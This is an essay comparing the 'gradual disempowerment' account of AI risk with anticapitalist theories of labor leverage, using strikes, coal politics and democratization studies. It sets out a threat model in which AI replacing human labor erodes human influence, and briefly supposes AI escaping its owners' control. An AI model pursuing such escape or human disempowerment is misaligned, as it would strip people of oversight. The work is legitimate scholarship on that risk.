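# Whether gradual-disempowerment accounts extend or displace anticapitalist critique

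## What the two bodies of thought claim

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence replaces people in them step by step. It could happen without a sudden takeover by machines and without anyone intending it. Researchers in AI safety gave the idea its name and its fullest statement in January 2025. Anticapitalist critique is a much older and more varied family of arguments. They hold that an economy in which private owners hold the means of production (land, factories, machines, software) and hire wage labor to work them for profit exploits, dominates or harms people. Karl Marx is the best-known author in this tradition, though many anticapitalists are not Marxists.

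Socialists have long held that a main source of whatever power ordinary people have is labor leverage, the ability to withhold work that employers and rulers need. Writers on gradual disempowerment have reached a similar view from a different starting point, and they add that AI may end this leverage.

By 2026 the worry had spread well beyond both camps. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, described a San Francisco consensus among doomers, lefties and libertarians about what AI would do to workers, and a new local fear that ordinary people will lose their economic leverage as automation takes their jobs. In the left press, Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) named the Gradual Disempowerment website among the forecasts that computer scientists were putting before a wider public. It also raised a suspicion that comes naturally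 to socialists, that companies selling automation software profit when people believe it will save labor.

According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the real danger may be capitalism rather than AI. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". If Hinton is right, gradual disempowerment may be a late stage of a process that critics of capitalism already describe. This is the extension reading, in which the newer account widens the left's argument about labor leverage, so that what held for workers facing employers also holds for citizens facing governments. On the displacement reading, the newer account replaces a conflict between classes with a conflict between humans and machines, and leaves out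 the people who own the machines.

### Six claims about institutions that need people

In most stories of AI catastrophe, a system far cleverer than its makers escapes their control and takes over quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, describes a slower route that requires no such escape. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the paper in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper's argument has six claims.

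1. People depend on a few very large systems, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, and at present these systems serve human interests roughly, if imperfectly.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer the systems on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human work and human thought, and so cannot do without people.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both of these supports weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
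4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI can chase those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems act on one another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn reshape the economy, so a failure in one spreads to the rest.
6. If the drift continues, and above all if it continues in several systems together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, with no way back. That would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

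In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions. They call alignment explicit when institutions serve people because people deliberately steer them, and implicit when institutions serve people because they depend on people's work and thought. Neither term implies approval, since an economy can be "aligned" in this sense while treating many people badly. In a footnote, they decline to judge whether present arrangements are just.

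The coffee supply chain, one of the paper's own examples, illustrates the distinction. Coffee drinkers steer the chain explicitly when they change brands, pay extra for beans from a certified farm, or vote for a party that promises to restrict pesticides. The chain also needs pickers, dockers, truck drivers and bookkeepers, and this need creates implicit alignment, which nobody voted for and most people would not think of as a form of influence. A roaster who wants workers to turn up has to pay them enough to live on, and a government that wants the export revenue has some reason to keep the roads open and the pickers healthy. The workers spend their wages, partly on coffee, and occasionally balk at an order that seems dangerous or crooked.

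If machines pick the beans, drive the trucks and keep the books, the drinker can still steer explicitly by changing brands, but only while the drinker has money, and most people get their money from wages. The third claim, that deliberate steering relies on the dependence underneath it, matters most here. If enough wages disappear, so does consumer choice. Firms run by AI might then be better customers for one another than people are, buying electricity, chips and land, and a hillside that used to grow coffee might earn more under solar panels. The fourth and fifth claims also apply to this case. A coffee company can already gain by selling people more than is good for them, and AI would help it do so. The company can spend the proceeds on lobbying against the pesticide law and on advertising that presents the whole development as progress.

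Competition drives the process. A firm or government that keeps people in jobs that machines do better falls behind those that automate, so each may automate even though none would have chosen the result for the world. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any person or AI intending harm, and it implies that good intentions at any single firm make little difference.

Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Pensioners, for example, do no paid work, yet politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to show both that people without work would lose their wages and that votes would count for less in a state whose revenue, armies and offices no longer depended on the population. The second claim is about what keeps elections meaningful, which is harder to establish than a claim about the labor market. Their classification of strikes and unions as explicit steering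 raises a similar difficulty, because a strike works only where somebody needs the labor.

How bad the result would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while they stay comfortable or even grow richer. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer reliably secure what they need to live, because AI-run activity outcompetes them for resources.

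Some critics think gradual disempowerment will not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups Kulveit and colleagues' account with other gradual scenarios that all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI, and judges their forecasts rather unlikely. Even if that judgment is right, it could still be true that people would lose their influence if AI did replace them throughout the economy and the state. This conditional claim is where the account resembles the left's argument, and a reader can examine it without settling the forecast.

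### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) tell a closely related story, with more clearly defined actors, in *The Intelligence Curse*. They wrote this series of essays in April, a few months after the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and they link to that paper's website. The essays are about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), using OpenAI's definition of a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

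Gradual-disempowerment accounts start by asking why powerful actors, meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources, treat ordinary people as well as they do. Their answer is self-interest rather than kindness. People yield a return, usually in taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by credibly threatening a regime. States build schools because educated citizens pay more tax. Silicon Valley firms used to do their engineers' laundry, which added little to revenue but might keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor.

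Drago and Laine conclude that powerful actors that create and use general intelligence "will lose their incentives to invest in people", because people will no longer yield a return once AI does the work. They call this thesis the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of states whose rulers live off oil or minerals and so have little need for a productive population.

Drago and Laine respond to the common claim that some jobs will always be safe because customers want a human to do them. They accept that parents would rather have a person than a machine teach their children, but say that somebody must still have a reason to pay for the school. This is their most useful argument, because it shifts attention from what AI can do to who would fund anything for people who can no longer pay for it by working.

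Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers at large white-collar firms from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. Companies first stop hiring juniors, then lay off employees and managers at successively higher levels until only the top executives remain. At a few firms, perhaps even the top executives are replaced. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, investors' doubts and union pressure could slow this process, and describe it as a default that policy could alter.

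Gradual-disempowerment accounts describe a wide range of outcomes. In the best of the default outcomes, the world resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without capital can change anything. In a worse one, AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power, and whoever owned capital at the right moment founds a permanent aristocracy. In the worst, humanity dies out, possibly because money and power have long favored AI over human prosperity. A socialist would readily recognize the aristocracy, but the extinction scenario is different because the owners of capital die too.

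The two accounts describe the same outcome but differ over what causes it. Drago and Laine attribute it to identifiable organizations responding to changed incentives, while Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to the drift of whole systems, which leaves the organizations inside them little choice. Later writers have tended to combine the two. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), for instance, takes the idea of gradual disempowerment from Kulveit and colleagues, adds the comparison with oil states, and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

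### Three strands of anticapitalist critique

There is no single anticapitalist view. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who spent much of his career making the concept of class precise, warns in *A Framework of Class Analysis in the Marxist Tradition* that even avowed Marxists agree on none of the core concepts. He borrows Alvin Gouldner's phrase "speech community" for what holds them together. For Wright, class relations exist where people have unequal rights and powers over productive resources and over what those resources yield. The main contrast under capitalism is between those who own the means of production and those who own only their capacity to work. Someone who collects old machines becomes a capitalist only by hiring people to run them and keeping the profit.

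Three strands of argument grow from this contrast, and they support different comparisons with gradual disempowerment. They are exploitation, unequal power and impersonal compulsion.

The charge of exploitation is that owners take part of what workers produce. Suppose a baker's work adds $300 a day to what a bakery earns, after flour, rent and wear on the ovens, and the baker is paid $200. The owner keeps the other $100 and, the critic says, gets it by owning the bakery rather than by baking. Wright sets three conditions for calling such a relation exploitative: the owners' material welfare depends on the workers' deprivation, this dependence rests on excluding the workers from productive resources such as the ovens, and the exclusion allows the owners to appropriate the workers' labor effort.

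Wright uses the term "nonexploitative economic oppression" for cases that meet the conditions of deprivation and exclusion but involve no taking of labor. The privileged gain from shutting others out and have no further use for them. His example is European settlers in North America, who took the land but did not rely on Native American labor. When Native Americans resisted, Wright argues, a strategy of genocide was open to the settlers. White settlers in South Africa also dispossessed the indigenous population, but they then depended on its labor, on farms and later in mines. Exploitation harms people, but it also restrains exploiters because they need the exploited alive and working.

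The strand of anticapitalist critique concerned with unequal power starts from the fact that workers must sell their labor to live, and an owner can usually wait longer for a worker than a worker can wait for a wage. Wright argues that exploitation also gives the exploited real power, because employers can never fully command effort: "human beings are conscious agents, not robots". Workers can slow down, work badly or stop, and employers must spend money on supervisors and penalties to prevent it. Wright was writing about class and meant the robots as a figure of speech. In light of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the remark looks more like a condition of workers' power that might cease to hold.

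In *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, Samuel Arnold argues that better bargaining conditions would not do enough to correct the imbalance of power between capitalists and workers. In his view, market pressure obliges capitalists to maximize profit, so they must often use their power against workers' interests, whatever they might personally prefer. He concludes that capitalists dominate workers even under friendlier versions of capitalism, including those where firms compete hard for labor and everyone receives an unconditional income. His argument combines the complaint about owners' power with a different complaint, that owners are not free agents either.

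That is the strand of impersonal compulsion, which Mau (2021) sets out carefully in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, a title that borrows Marx's phrase. Mau observes that theories of power usually recognize violence, which acts on bodies, and ideology, which acts on how people understand the world. Marx had noticed a third kind, economic power, which acts on people's surroundings. It rearranges the material conditions under which they must live so that the sensible thing for them to do is also profitable for somebody else. Whereas a slave works under direct threat, a wage worker may leave any particular employer at any time but has to work for some employer, having no other way to eat.

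Owners are under compulsion too. Firms that sell the same thing must match one another's costs, and the market enforces this whether or not anyone believes in it. A coffee roaster who pays double the going wage and can't recover the cost through higher prices or productivity will soon go out of business. Mau calls competition a form of domination to which everyone is subject. He distinguishes four ways in which this power is impersonal. It belongs to a social logic rather than to any person or group. It doesn't tie workers to a particular owner. Some of its workings, such as price changes, can't be traced to anyone's decision. And it acts on people's environment instead of addressing them.

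Some Marxists go further. Value-form theorists, including Michael Heinrich, Robert Kurz and Moishe Postone, hold that the domination of everyone by market value is the basic fact about capitalism, and that the domination of workers by owners derives from it. Mau disagrees. He argues that market value can dominate a whole society only where most people have lost direct access to the means of living and must sell their labor. He also argues that competition affects everyone but still strengthens owners as a class, because through it they divide among themselves what workers as a whole produce.

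Mau also defines class by people's relation to the conditions they need in order to live, rather than by exploitation. His definition includes the unemployed and those who do unpaid work at home. The choice of definition matters for a person whose labor nobody wants, who would no longer be in the class relation if class meant exploitation. If class means lacking access to productive property, that person is in it as deeply as anyone can be.

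### Four tests

"Extend" and "displace" are loose enough that two writers could agree on every fact and still choose different words. Comparing the accounts on four points makes the choice more definite, though the answer may differ from point to point. For example, two accounts can share an explanation but recommend opposite policies, in which case the newer one extends the older one's theory and displaces its politics.

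**Is the mechanism the same?** This comparison draws on the claims that people have influence when others need their work (unequal power) and that competition pushes firms to replace them (impersonal compulsion). It would favor extension if the dependence that lets workers bargain with employers is the same kind that makes states heed their citizens, and if the pressure to automate is the familiar pressure to cut costs. It would favor displacement if people lost influence mainly through something anticapitalist theory cannot account for, such as AI systems pursuing aims that serve no owner. Similar conclusions alone should not count as extension, because both accounts could predict powerless workers for unrelated reasons.

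Anticapitalist critique explains who wins and who loses through exploitation, in which owners gain what workers lose. Gradual-disempowerment accounts extend that critique only if the division still follows ownership, with the holders of AI on one side and nearly everyone else on the other. To displace it, they must show a division between humans and machines, in which owners eventually lose control along with everyone else. Timing complicates this distinction, since owners might gain for decades before losing anything, and a long enough gain would give them a strong reason to continue. The distinction also depends on how class is defined. Owners who no longer needed workers would no longer be exploiting them in Wright's sense, so this outcome would count as extension only if class rests on ownership, as it does for Mau. If AI escaped its owners' control altogether, the closest concept in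 the older literature would be impersonal compulsion, a power that already belongs to no one in particular.

**Do they judge the present in the same way?** Anticapitalists who object to exploitation and unequal power are objecting to the economy as it is now, before AI changes anything. Wright credits capitalism with creating enough productive capacity for a far more equal society, but argues that it also blocks the way there. Kulveit and colleagues start from systems that serve people roughly well, and Drago and Laine credit capitalism's incentives with much of modern freedom. If someone can accept the gradual-disempowerment account while believing that the present economy wrongs its workers and that AI would make this worse, that supports the view that the account extends anticapitalist critique. If the account works only on the assumption that the present economy is sound and needs protecting,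 it leaves out the older objection, which supports displacement.

**Do they call for the same remedies?** Wright distinguishes anticapitalists who want a revolutionary break from those who would transform capitalism gradually from within. Both groups want to change who owns and controls productive property. That might be enough if the problem is unequal power, which depends on who holds what. It might not be enough if the problem is impersonal compulsion, because publicly owned or worker-owned firms that still had to compete might replace people just as fast. On remedies, gradual-disempowerment accounts would extend anticapitalist critique if changing ownership and control, together with whatever limits on competition socialists already favor, would also preserve human influence over AI. They would displace it if human influence could vanish under any form of ownership, or if saving it required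 workers to put off their claims against owners and join them in a common defense against machines.

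## How workers get power from being needed

Being needed is only part of what gives workers leverage. Serfs and slaves did indispensable work for centuries and had very little power. Whether gradual disempowerment works by the same mechanism as labor leverage therefore depends on what else that leverage requires.

### Position and organization

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright 2000) distinguishes structural from associational power, terms that many later writers on labor use. Structural power is the power workers have simply because of their place in the economic system. Individuals have it in a tight labor market, where they can quit and find another job within days, and groups have it when they hold a strategic position in a key industry. Associational power comes from workers' collective organizations, chiefly unions and parties. Wright also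 counts works councils, workers' seats on company boards and sometimes community organizations.

Wright treated power as relational. When workers and owners want conflicting things, what workers can get depends partly on how well they can counter the owners' power. So if an employer finds another way to get the work done, its workers can lose power even though nothing about them has changed.

*Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of workers' movements since 1870, divides structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live for a while without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when they work in a tightly connected process, where a stoppage at one point halts production far beyond it.

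These two kinds of structural power can move in opposite directions, as they did under mass production. The assembly line made craft skills obsolete and let employers hire people with no industrial experience, which reduced workers' marketplace power. Early twentieth-century observers were sure that mass production would destroy the labor movement. But it also let a few well-placed activists stop a whole plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop a whole company. The General Motors strikers of 1936–37 were easy to replace on the labor market, but the line was very hard to run without them. The socialist group rs21, summarizing Silver's account of the strikes, notes that an occupation led to a wave of strikes at a time of high unemployment and weak unions.

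Workers get little power from being needed unless they can act together. In *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani explains why owners have less need to organize. On his account, the rich also get their power from being needed, because governments depend on a healthy economy for revenue and the economy depends on investment. Governments therefore defer to investors even when no investor holds office. An investor can use this power alone by withholding money, while a worker who withholds labor alone usually just loses the job.

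Organization is of limited use to people whose work nobody would miss. They can march, vote and petition, but if they strike, the employer loses nothing. Being needed and being organized also tend to reinforce each other. Silver describes a vicious circle that many scholars attributed to globalization: when jobs are scarce, unions win less for their members, members lose faith in them, and the weakened unions can no longer defend the welfare benefits that had made workers less desperate for jobs.

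Workers can also get leverage from the benefits their cooperation brings employers. Wright argued that employers do best when workers are thoroughly disorganized and do worse as workers organize, until unions become strong enough to help employers as well. Strong unions can organize training, help to manage the wider economy, and persuade members to accept new technology in return for job security. He called this a reverse-J curve, after the shape of the graph. The upward part of the curve depends on employers gaining from workers' cooperation, so an employer who could run the firm without workers would have nothing to gain from strong unions.

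### A strike at a port

Suppose a port's owner loses $10 million for every day its dockers strike, and their union has saved enough to support a 20-day strike. The union asks for a raise that would cost the owner $60 million over the life of the contract. A strike would cost the owner that much in six days and could cost $200 million in total, so an owner who thinks only about money will agree to the raise.

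The owner then installs automated cranes and trucks that can keep 80 percent of the port's output moving without the dockers. Each day of a strike now costs the owner $2 million, and the longest strike the union can afford costs the owner $40 million, so refusing the union's demand is now cheaper than paying it. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of automation.

| Share of output the machines cover | Owner's loss per day | Owner's loss over 20 days | Strike days that cost as much as the raise |
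|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $200 million | 6 |
| 80 percent | $2 million | $40 million | 30 |
| 95 percent | $0.5 million | $10 million | 120 |
| All | $0 | $0 | No number is enough |

The threat is the owner's loss per day multiplied by the number of days the strikers can hold out. The loss per day mostly reflects structural power, and the number of days mostly reflects associational power. Because the two multiply, a union can make up for a weaker position by organizing better. The dockers could restore their original $200 million threat at 80 percent automation if they raised enough money to stay out for 100 days. At full automation, the owner would lose nothing from a strike, however long the dockers could stay out.

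The example leaves out the wages the owner saves during a strike and the customers the owner may lose for good afterward. More importantly, the 80 percent figure assumes that the machines keep running no matter who walks out. If forty technicians maintain the cranes and they join the strike, the daily loss could return to $10 million, and each technician would then have far more leverage than any docker had. Silver makes a similar point about just-in-time production, in which factories hold few spare parts and depend on punctual deliveries. In some settings it makes firms more vulnerable to stoppages, including those by transport workers, although many scholars expected it to weaken labor.

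The damage can also reach the government. Silver cites the historian Charles Bergquist's observation that small groups of workers on the docks, railways and airports of poorer countries have been able to disrupt an entire economy. If most of a country's exports leave through one port, its government has a stake in the dockers' contract.

### The reserve army

A port owner can also replace strikers with other people, and Marx thought that machinery helped to supply them. When a mill buys looms that let one weaver do the work of ten, the other nine have to look for jobs elsewhere. They join the unemployed and underemployed people whom Marx called the reserve army of labor, a phrase Friedrich Engels had already used in 1845. Employers benefit from these people even without hiring them, because the weaver who kept the job asks for less, knowing that they could take it.

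Economists disagreed from the beginning about how far this process could go. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) compares Marx on this point with David Ricardo, the English economist who wrote about half a century before *Capital*. Ricardo at first expected machinery to benefit everyone, since goods would get cheaper and other industries would hire the dismissed workers. He later recognized that profits and rents could rise while the total of profits, rents and wages did not. The dismissed workers would then find work only if the rich spent their gains in ways that created jobs, such as on servants or wars. Ricardo therefore thought lasting technological unemployment was a serious danger.

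On Liu's reading, Marx thought capitalism was unlikely to stop needing workers, despite his harsh criticism of the system. Marx argued that profit comes from employing workers, so capital as a whole cannot do without them. Displaced workers are also so poor that they will accept low pay, which gives firms less reason to buy expensive machines. Liu judges that Marx's prediction has been correct so far, pointing to Amazon, which has automated much of its logistics while becoming the second-largest employer.

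The argument from cheap labor has a limit, because people cannot go on working for less than a subsistence wage, while the price of a machine has no such floor. Marx's word "reserve" implies that employers may want to hire the surplus population. If machines became cheaper than a subsistence wage, the surplus population would no longer be a reserve in that sense, and it would not push down anyone's wages because no one would be competing with it for work.

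Until now, employers who escaped one group of workers have usually come to depend on another. Silver gives the example of industry moving to countries with cheaper labor. This weakened workers in the places that factories left, but it created new working classes in strategic industries in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, whose workers built strong labor movements. These movements raised wages and, Silver argues, helped spread democracy in the late twentieth century.

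### Coal, oil and the vote

The politically ambitious part of the left's argument is that workers' leverage also won democratic rights. Chibber (2026) argues in *How Capitalism Undermines Democracy* that every democratic right people now have was won against the objections of the capitalist class. If he is right, labor leverage explains much of what citizens can expect from the state as well as what employees can expect from the boss.

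In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) traces workers' power to the way coal was produced and moved. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries drew their energy from a small number of coalfields. The coal traveled from the mine to the railway, the port, the factory and the power station along a few narrow routes. Large numbers of workers had to gather at the junctions, where they could slow or cut off the flow of energy. Wood, wind and water power came from many scattered sources and had never given any group of workers this opportunity.

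Coal miners used the power of being needed by going on strike. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries, and twice as often as workers in tobacco manufacturing, the next most strike-prone industry. Mitchell attributes part of this militancy to how they worked. A pair of miners usually had a section of the seam to themselves, decided where to cut, and rarely saw a supervisor. Many strikes were attempts to defend that independence against mechanization, longer hours or lower pay.

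In Germany, two waves of coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into abandoning Bismarck's hard line on social policy. The following March he convened an international conference on labor standards in mining. On the day it opened, miners in England and Wales began a strike that drew 260,000 men, women and children, and the press warned that the factories of the north were about to run out of coal.

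Socialists revised their theory as a result. In 1873 Engels had dismissed the general strike as a political weapon because he thought workers organized well enough to carry one out would already be strong enough to overthrow the state. Rosa Luxemburg, writing in 1906 after a wave of strikes had paralyzed Russia, argued that separate economic disputes could join into a single force without a unified movement to direct them. Mitchell thinks the railways and canals, and the coal they carried, did much to connect these disputes. By the 1920s British and American miners, dockers and railwaymen had formed what he calls a "triple alliance" able to shut down the energy system.

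Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017), summarizing Mitchell's later book, explains that coal needed people at every stage, down to the stokers who shoveled it into the furnace. Oil flows through pipelines and tankers and needs far fewer workers. According to Progressive Economics Forum's *Technology and Democracy (continued)* (2019), Mitchell holds that the United States deliberately promoted the switch from coal to oil after the Second World War, partly to weaken the power of workers in coal-based industry. Johnson (2022), in *Carbon Democracy*, adds that the new system let companies get around workers in the Middle East who might otherwise have stopped the flow of oil to press their democratic claims. Unlike theorists of the rentier state, who look mainly at what governments do with oil money, Mitchell focuses on how workers handle the fuel.

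It is harder to establish how much of this anyone intended. In *McJihad*, Morris (2017) reports Mitchell's quotation from Winston Churchill, who wrote after the strikes of 1911–12 that the general strike "is a factor which must be dealt with". Morris connects the quotation with the British navy's change from coal to oil. But a reader of the Progressive Economics Forum's summary objected that cars can't run on coal and that their spread explains the rise of oil quite well. Both explanations may be partly true. The motive matters less than the effect for the theory of leverage, because miners would have lost their power over the economy even if all the oil had gone into family cars.

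A review in Humanities Underground makes the deeper complaint that Mitchell ends up treating relations between physical objects as decisive and neglects the social and political setting. Mitchell denies that fuels determine politics and says that workers had to build alliances before their position gave them any power. But his evidence consists of well-chosen episodes, which show convincingly how a stoppage could frighten a government but not how often it did, or whether countries without coal miners took longer to become democratic. Also, the German episode concerned working conditions, and the Kaiser remained on the throne afterwards.

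### Counting workers and movements

Usmani tested the idea on a larger scale in a 2018 *American Journal of Sociology* article, also called *Democracy and the Class Struggle*. He hypothesized that democracy advances where ordinary people gain the ability to disrupt the economy. He measured that ability by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where labor movements have historically been strongest. He compared this share with the quality of democracy in dozens of countries over much of the modern period.

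Usmani found that, other things equal, democracy improved as more of a country's people worked in these industries. The other powerful factor was the strength of large landlords, which held democracy back. Landlords often relied on coerced labor, which democracy threatened, and they couldn't move their land abroad. He also found some evidence that democratic neighbors, education and, perhaps surprisingly, economic inequality made democratization more likely.

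Usmani's measure fits the theory reasonably well, but it cannot separate the two kinds of power. A miner holds a strategic position and also works beside hundreds of other miners, which makes organizing easier. Usmani mentions both advantages. A country where industrial employment grows is also changing in many other ways, and statistical controls can account for only some of them.

In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on the social makeup of movements opposing governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. They recorded which group dominated each movement, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants, or an ethnic or religious group. They then examined which movements led to democracy, and compared them with periods without organized mass opposition.

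*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), a summary for general readers by three political scientists, reports that movements dominated by industrial workers outperformed all other protest campaigns in bringing about democracy. The result for workers held up well when the researchers accounted for other explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The relationship was also stronger in urban societies than in rural ones, and in more recent decades.

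Workers may be quicker to join a revolt when a regime is already crumbling, in which case their presence would be a sign of democratization rather than its cause. The working-paper version, *Who Revolt?*, extends the data to 2012 and reports tests that account for opposition campaigns not arising at random. The link with industrial workers remained particularly robust. These tests can't rule out the objection entirely, but Usmani's study points the same way using quite different data, which makes coincidence less likely.

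Dahlum and colleagues explain the result more by workers' organization than by their position. Industrial workers, they argue, can use unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties to coordinate a challenge to a dictatorship. Their example from the Arab Spring is Tunisia, where organized labor was part of the broad coalition that helped bring about a peaceful transition. The Egyptian movement drew mainly on urban middle-class professionals, and Egypt returned to autocracy.

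All this evidence comes from industrial economies. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, with Dietrich Rueschemeyer, wrote the book that made the classic case that organized workers and their allies brought about democracy. In a retrospective in Democracy and Autocracy, Huber and Stephens stress that the book was about the industrial age. Even if factory workers were the people best placed to stop an industrial economy, other people may hold a similar position in later economies.

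### Did elites give the vote away?

Many political scientists doubt that pressure from below deserves so much of the credit. *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (Kadivar 2018) quotes Samuel Huntington's 1984 claim that mass popular actors have seldom if ever founded lasting democracies. On this view, elites extend political rights for their own reasons, most often because they are fighting one another and want allies or protection.

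Some historical cases support the idea that workers get power from being needed. Albertus's *Landowners and democracy* examines countries where even large landowners, supposedly democracy's most reliable enemies, supported it. *The Other First Wave* (Hartnett and Saleh, 2025) studies every speech by members of the Egyptian parliament between 1866 and 1882. Speeches in favor of democratic reform became much more common after the state defaulted on its debts in 1876, which arguably weakened the landed elite. The increase was greatest among a group of members from cotton-growing districts, where elites competed hardest for labor. Employers there needed workers so badly that they fought each other over who would control them.

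The usual reply is that elites often act under pressure even when they write the reforms themselves, as when a ruler signs a new constitution during mass protests. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes*, found that mass movements make a government more likely to change its own regime. After nonviolent movements, the change tends to be toward democracy. Violent movements more often precede changes that bring no gain in democracy, such as a leader's seizure of extra powers.

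In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen make the related argument that elites granted shorter working hours and more generous benefits when they feared revolution, above all after the Bolsheviks showed in 1917 that one could succeed.

This reply seems right, but it is a better defense of popular struggle than of labor leverage. Elites who fear a revolution fear for their property and their lives, and people can threaten both without doing any work that the elites need. Usmani rejects theories in which the poor win democracy through the threat of an unexpected rebellion, and argues that their leverage comes from their ability to disrupt the routines that make the rich rich. The frightened elites that Rasmussen and Knutsen describe fit the theories he rejects at least as well as they fit his own.

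### Being needed and fighting

The word "leverage" can obscure the difference between two claims, that rulers and employers provide for people because they need them, and that people win concessions because they organize and fight. Socialists have usually meant the second, in which people can win the fight because they are needed.

Owners provide what keeps workers useful out of self-interest, but workers generally have to fight for anything more. Suppose the port has no union, and the owner opens a clinic for the dockers, without anyone demanding it, because sick dockers move fewer containers. The owner decides what the clinic treats and has no business reason to treat a docker who has retired. A pension pays people who will never move another container, so the dockers will probably have to threaten a strike to get one.

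Peasants show that people can be needed without having much power. Agrarian rulers relied on them for food, taxes and soldiers, about as much as any ruler has ever relied on anyone. Yet in the data that Dahlum and colleagues collected, peasant-led movements seldom brought democracy, perhaps because they lacked either the power to change the regime or the motivation to make it democratic. Mitchell makes the same observation about people before the age of coal. In a passage from his book reproduced in *Democracy and fossil fuels* (2017), he says they had plenty of demands and lacked only "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen".

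During the world wars, governments' need for workers gave them a reason to make concessions, and workers' militancy pushed them to concede more. Silver describes how states came to depend on workers both in the arms factories and at the front. Workers used this stronger position in militant struggles, and governments tried to secure their loyalty by expanding their rights as citizens and as workers. Silver also warns that workers do not always use their bargaining power, so a government may depend heavily on people for a long time and concede very little.

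The two claims imply different outcomes when machines take over the work. If rulers provide for people only because they need them, provision should shrink as the need does, however well people organize. If people instead get what they fight for, they lose the strike but may keep other means of pressure, such as votes, boycotts, mass protest and the threat of revolt, and may hold on to rights they won while the strike still worked. On either view, the dockers should ask for a share in the cranes before the owner installs them.

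## What the left has said about capital that no longer needs workers

Some socialists would welcome a port run without dockers, because loading ships is hard work and most dockers do it for the wage. Marx thought true freedom began beyond the labor people must do to stay alive, and at times he imagined machinery reducing that labor to very little. During the 2010s, several left writers asked what would happen to workers if machinery did this. They disagreed sharply, even though they had read the same Marx and much the same news about robots.

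### Taking over the machines

The best-known hopeful answer is *Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. They want the left to demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) and an end to the belief that people must earn their keep. In the even more optimistic *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani expects automation, cheap solar power and other new technologies to make necessities so plentiful that charging for them would make little sense.

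On this view, the only problem with a self-driving crane is that it belongs to the port's owner, who keeps the savings. Under different ownership, the same crane would let the dockers work shorter days on full pay.

It is less clear how workers would gain control of the machines. In *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, the Marxist media scholars Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021) criticize Srnicek, Williams, Bastani and the journalist Paul Mason for dropping the antagonism between capital and labor, and so passing over the problem of how capitalism would end. This is a little unfair to Srnicek and Williams, who want a basic income partly because workers who can afford to quit can bargain harder. Still, their plan requires workers to gain power while demand for their work shrinks.

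Mason has since sounded less optimistic. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, he reports an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that wages would collapse if AI could handle tasks of any complexity and people could not. He expects AI to produce "massive asymmetries both of wealth and power" well before then.

### Four futures

Peter Frase had already separated the technical question from the political one in *Four Futures*, a 2011 *Jacobin* essay that he expanded into a book in 2016. He assumes that automation has gone as far as it can and that production needs no human labor. Energy and raw materials may then be plentiful or scarce, and people may share wealth as equals or live under an elite that controls it. These possibilities combine to give four societies, which Frase offers as simplified types rather than forecasts.

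| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism: people take what they need | Socialism: people plan and ration consumption together |
| **Hierarchy** | Rentism: people pay the owners of patents and copyrights | Exterminism: the rich abandon or kill the rest |

Frase's communists have something like the replicator in *Star Trek*, a device that makes any object on request. They still compete for reputation, but nobody can use it to control other people's access to food. His socialists have the replicator but not enough energy and materials to use it freely, so everyone receives a wage as a human right and spends it on a ration of these resources. The book, as Szetela (2020) summarizes it in a *Book Review*, changes this picture slightly, because its socialist future still has necessary work and national service might supply some of the labor.

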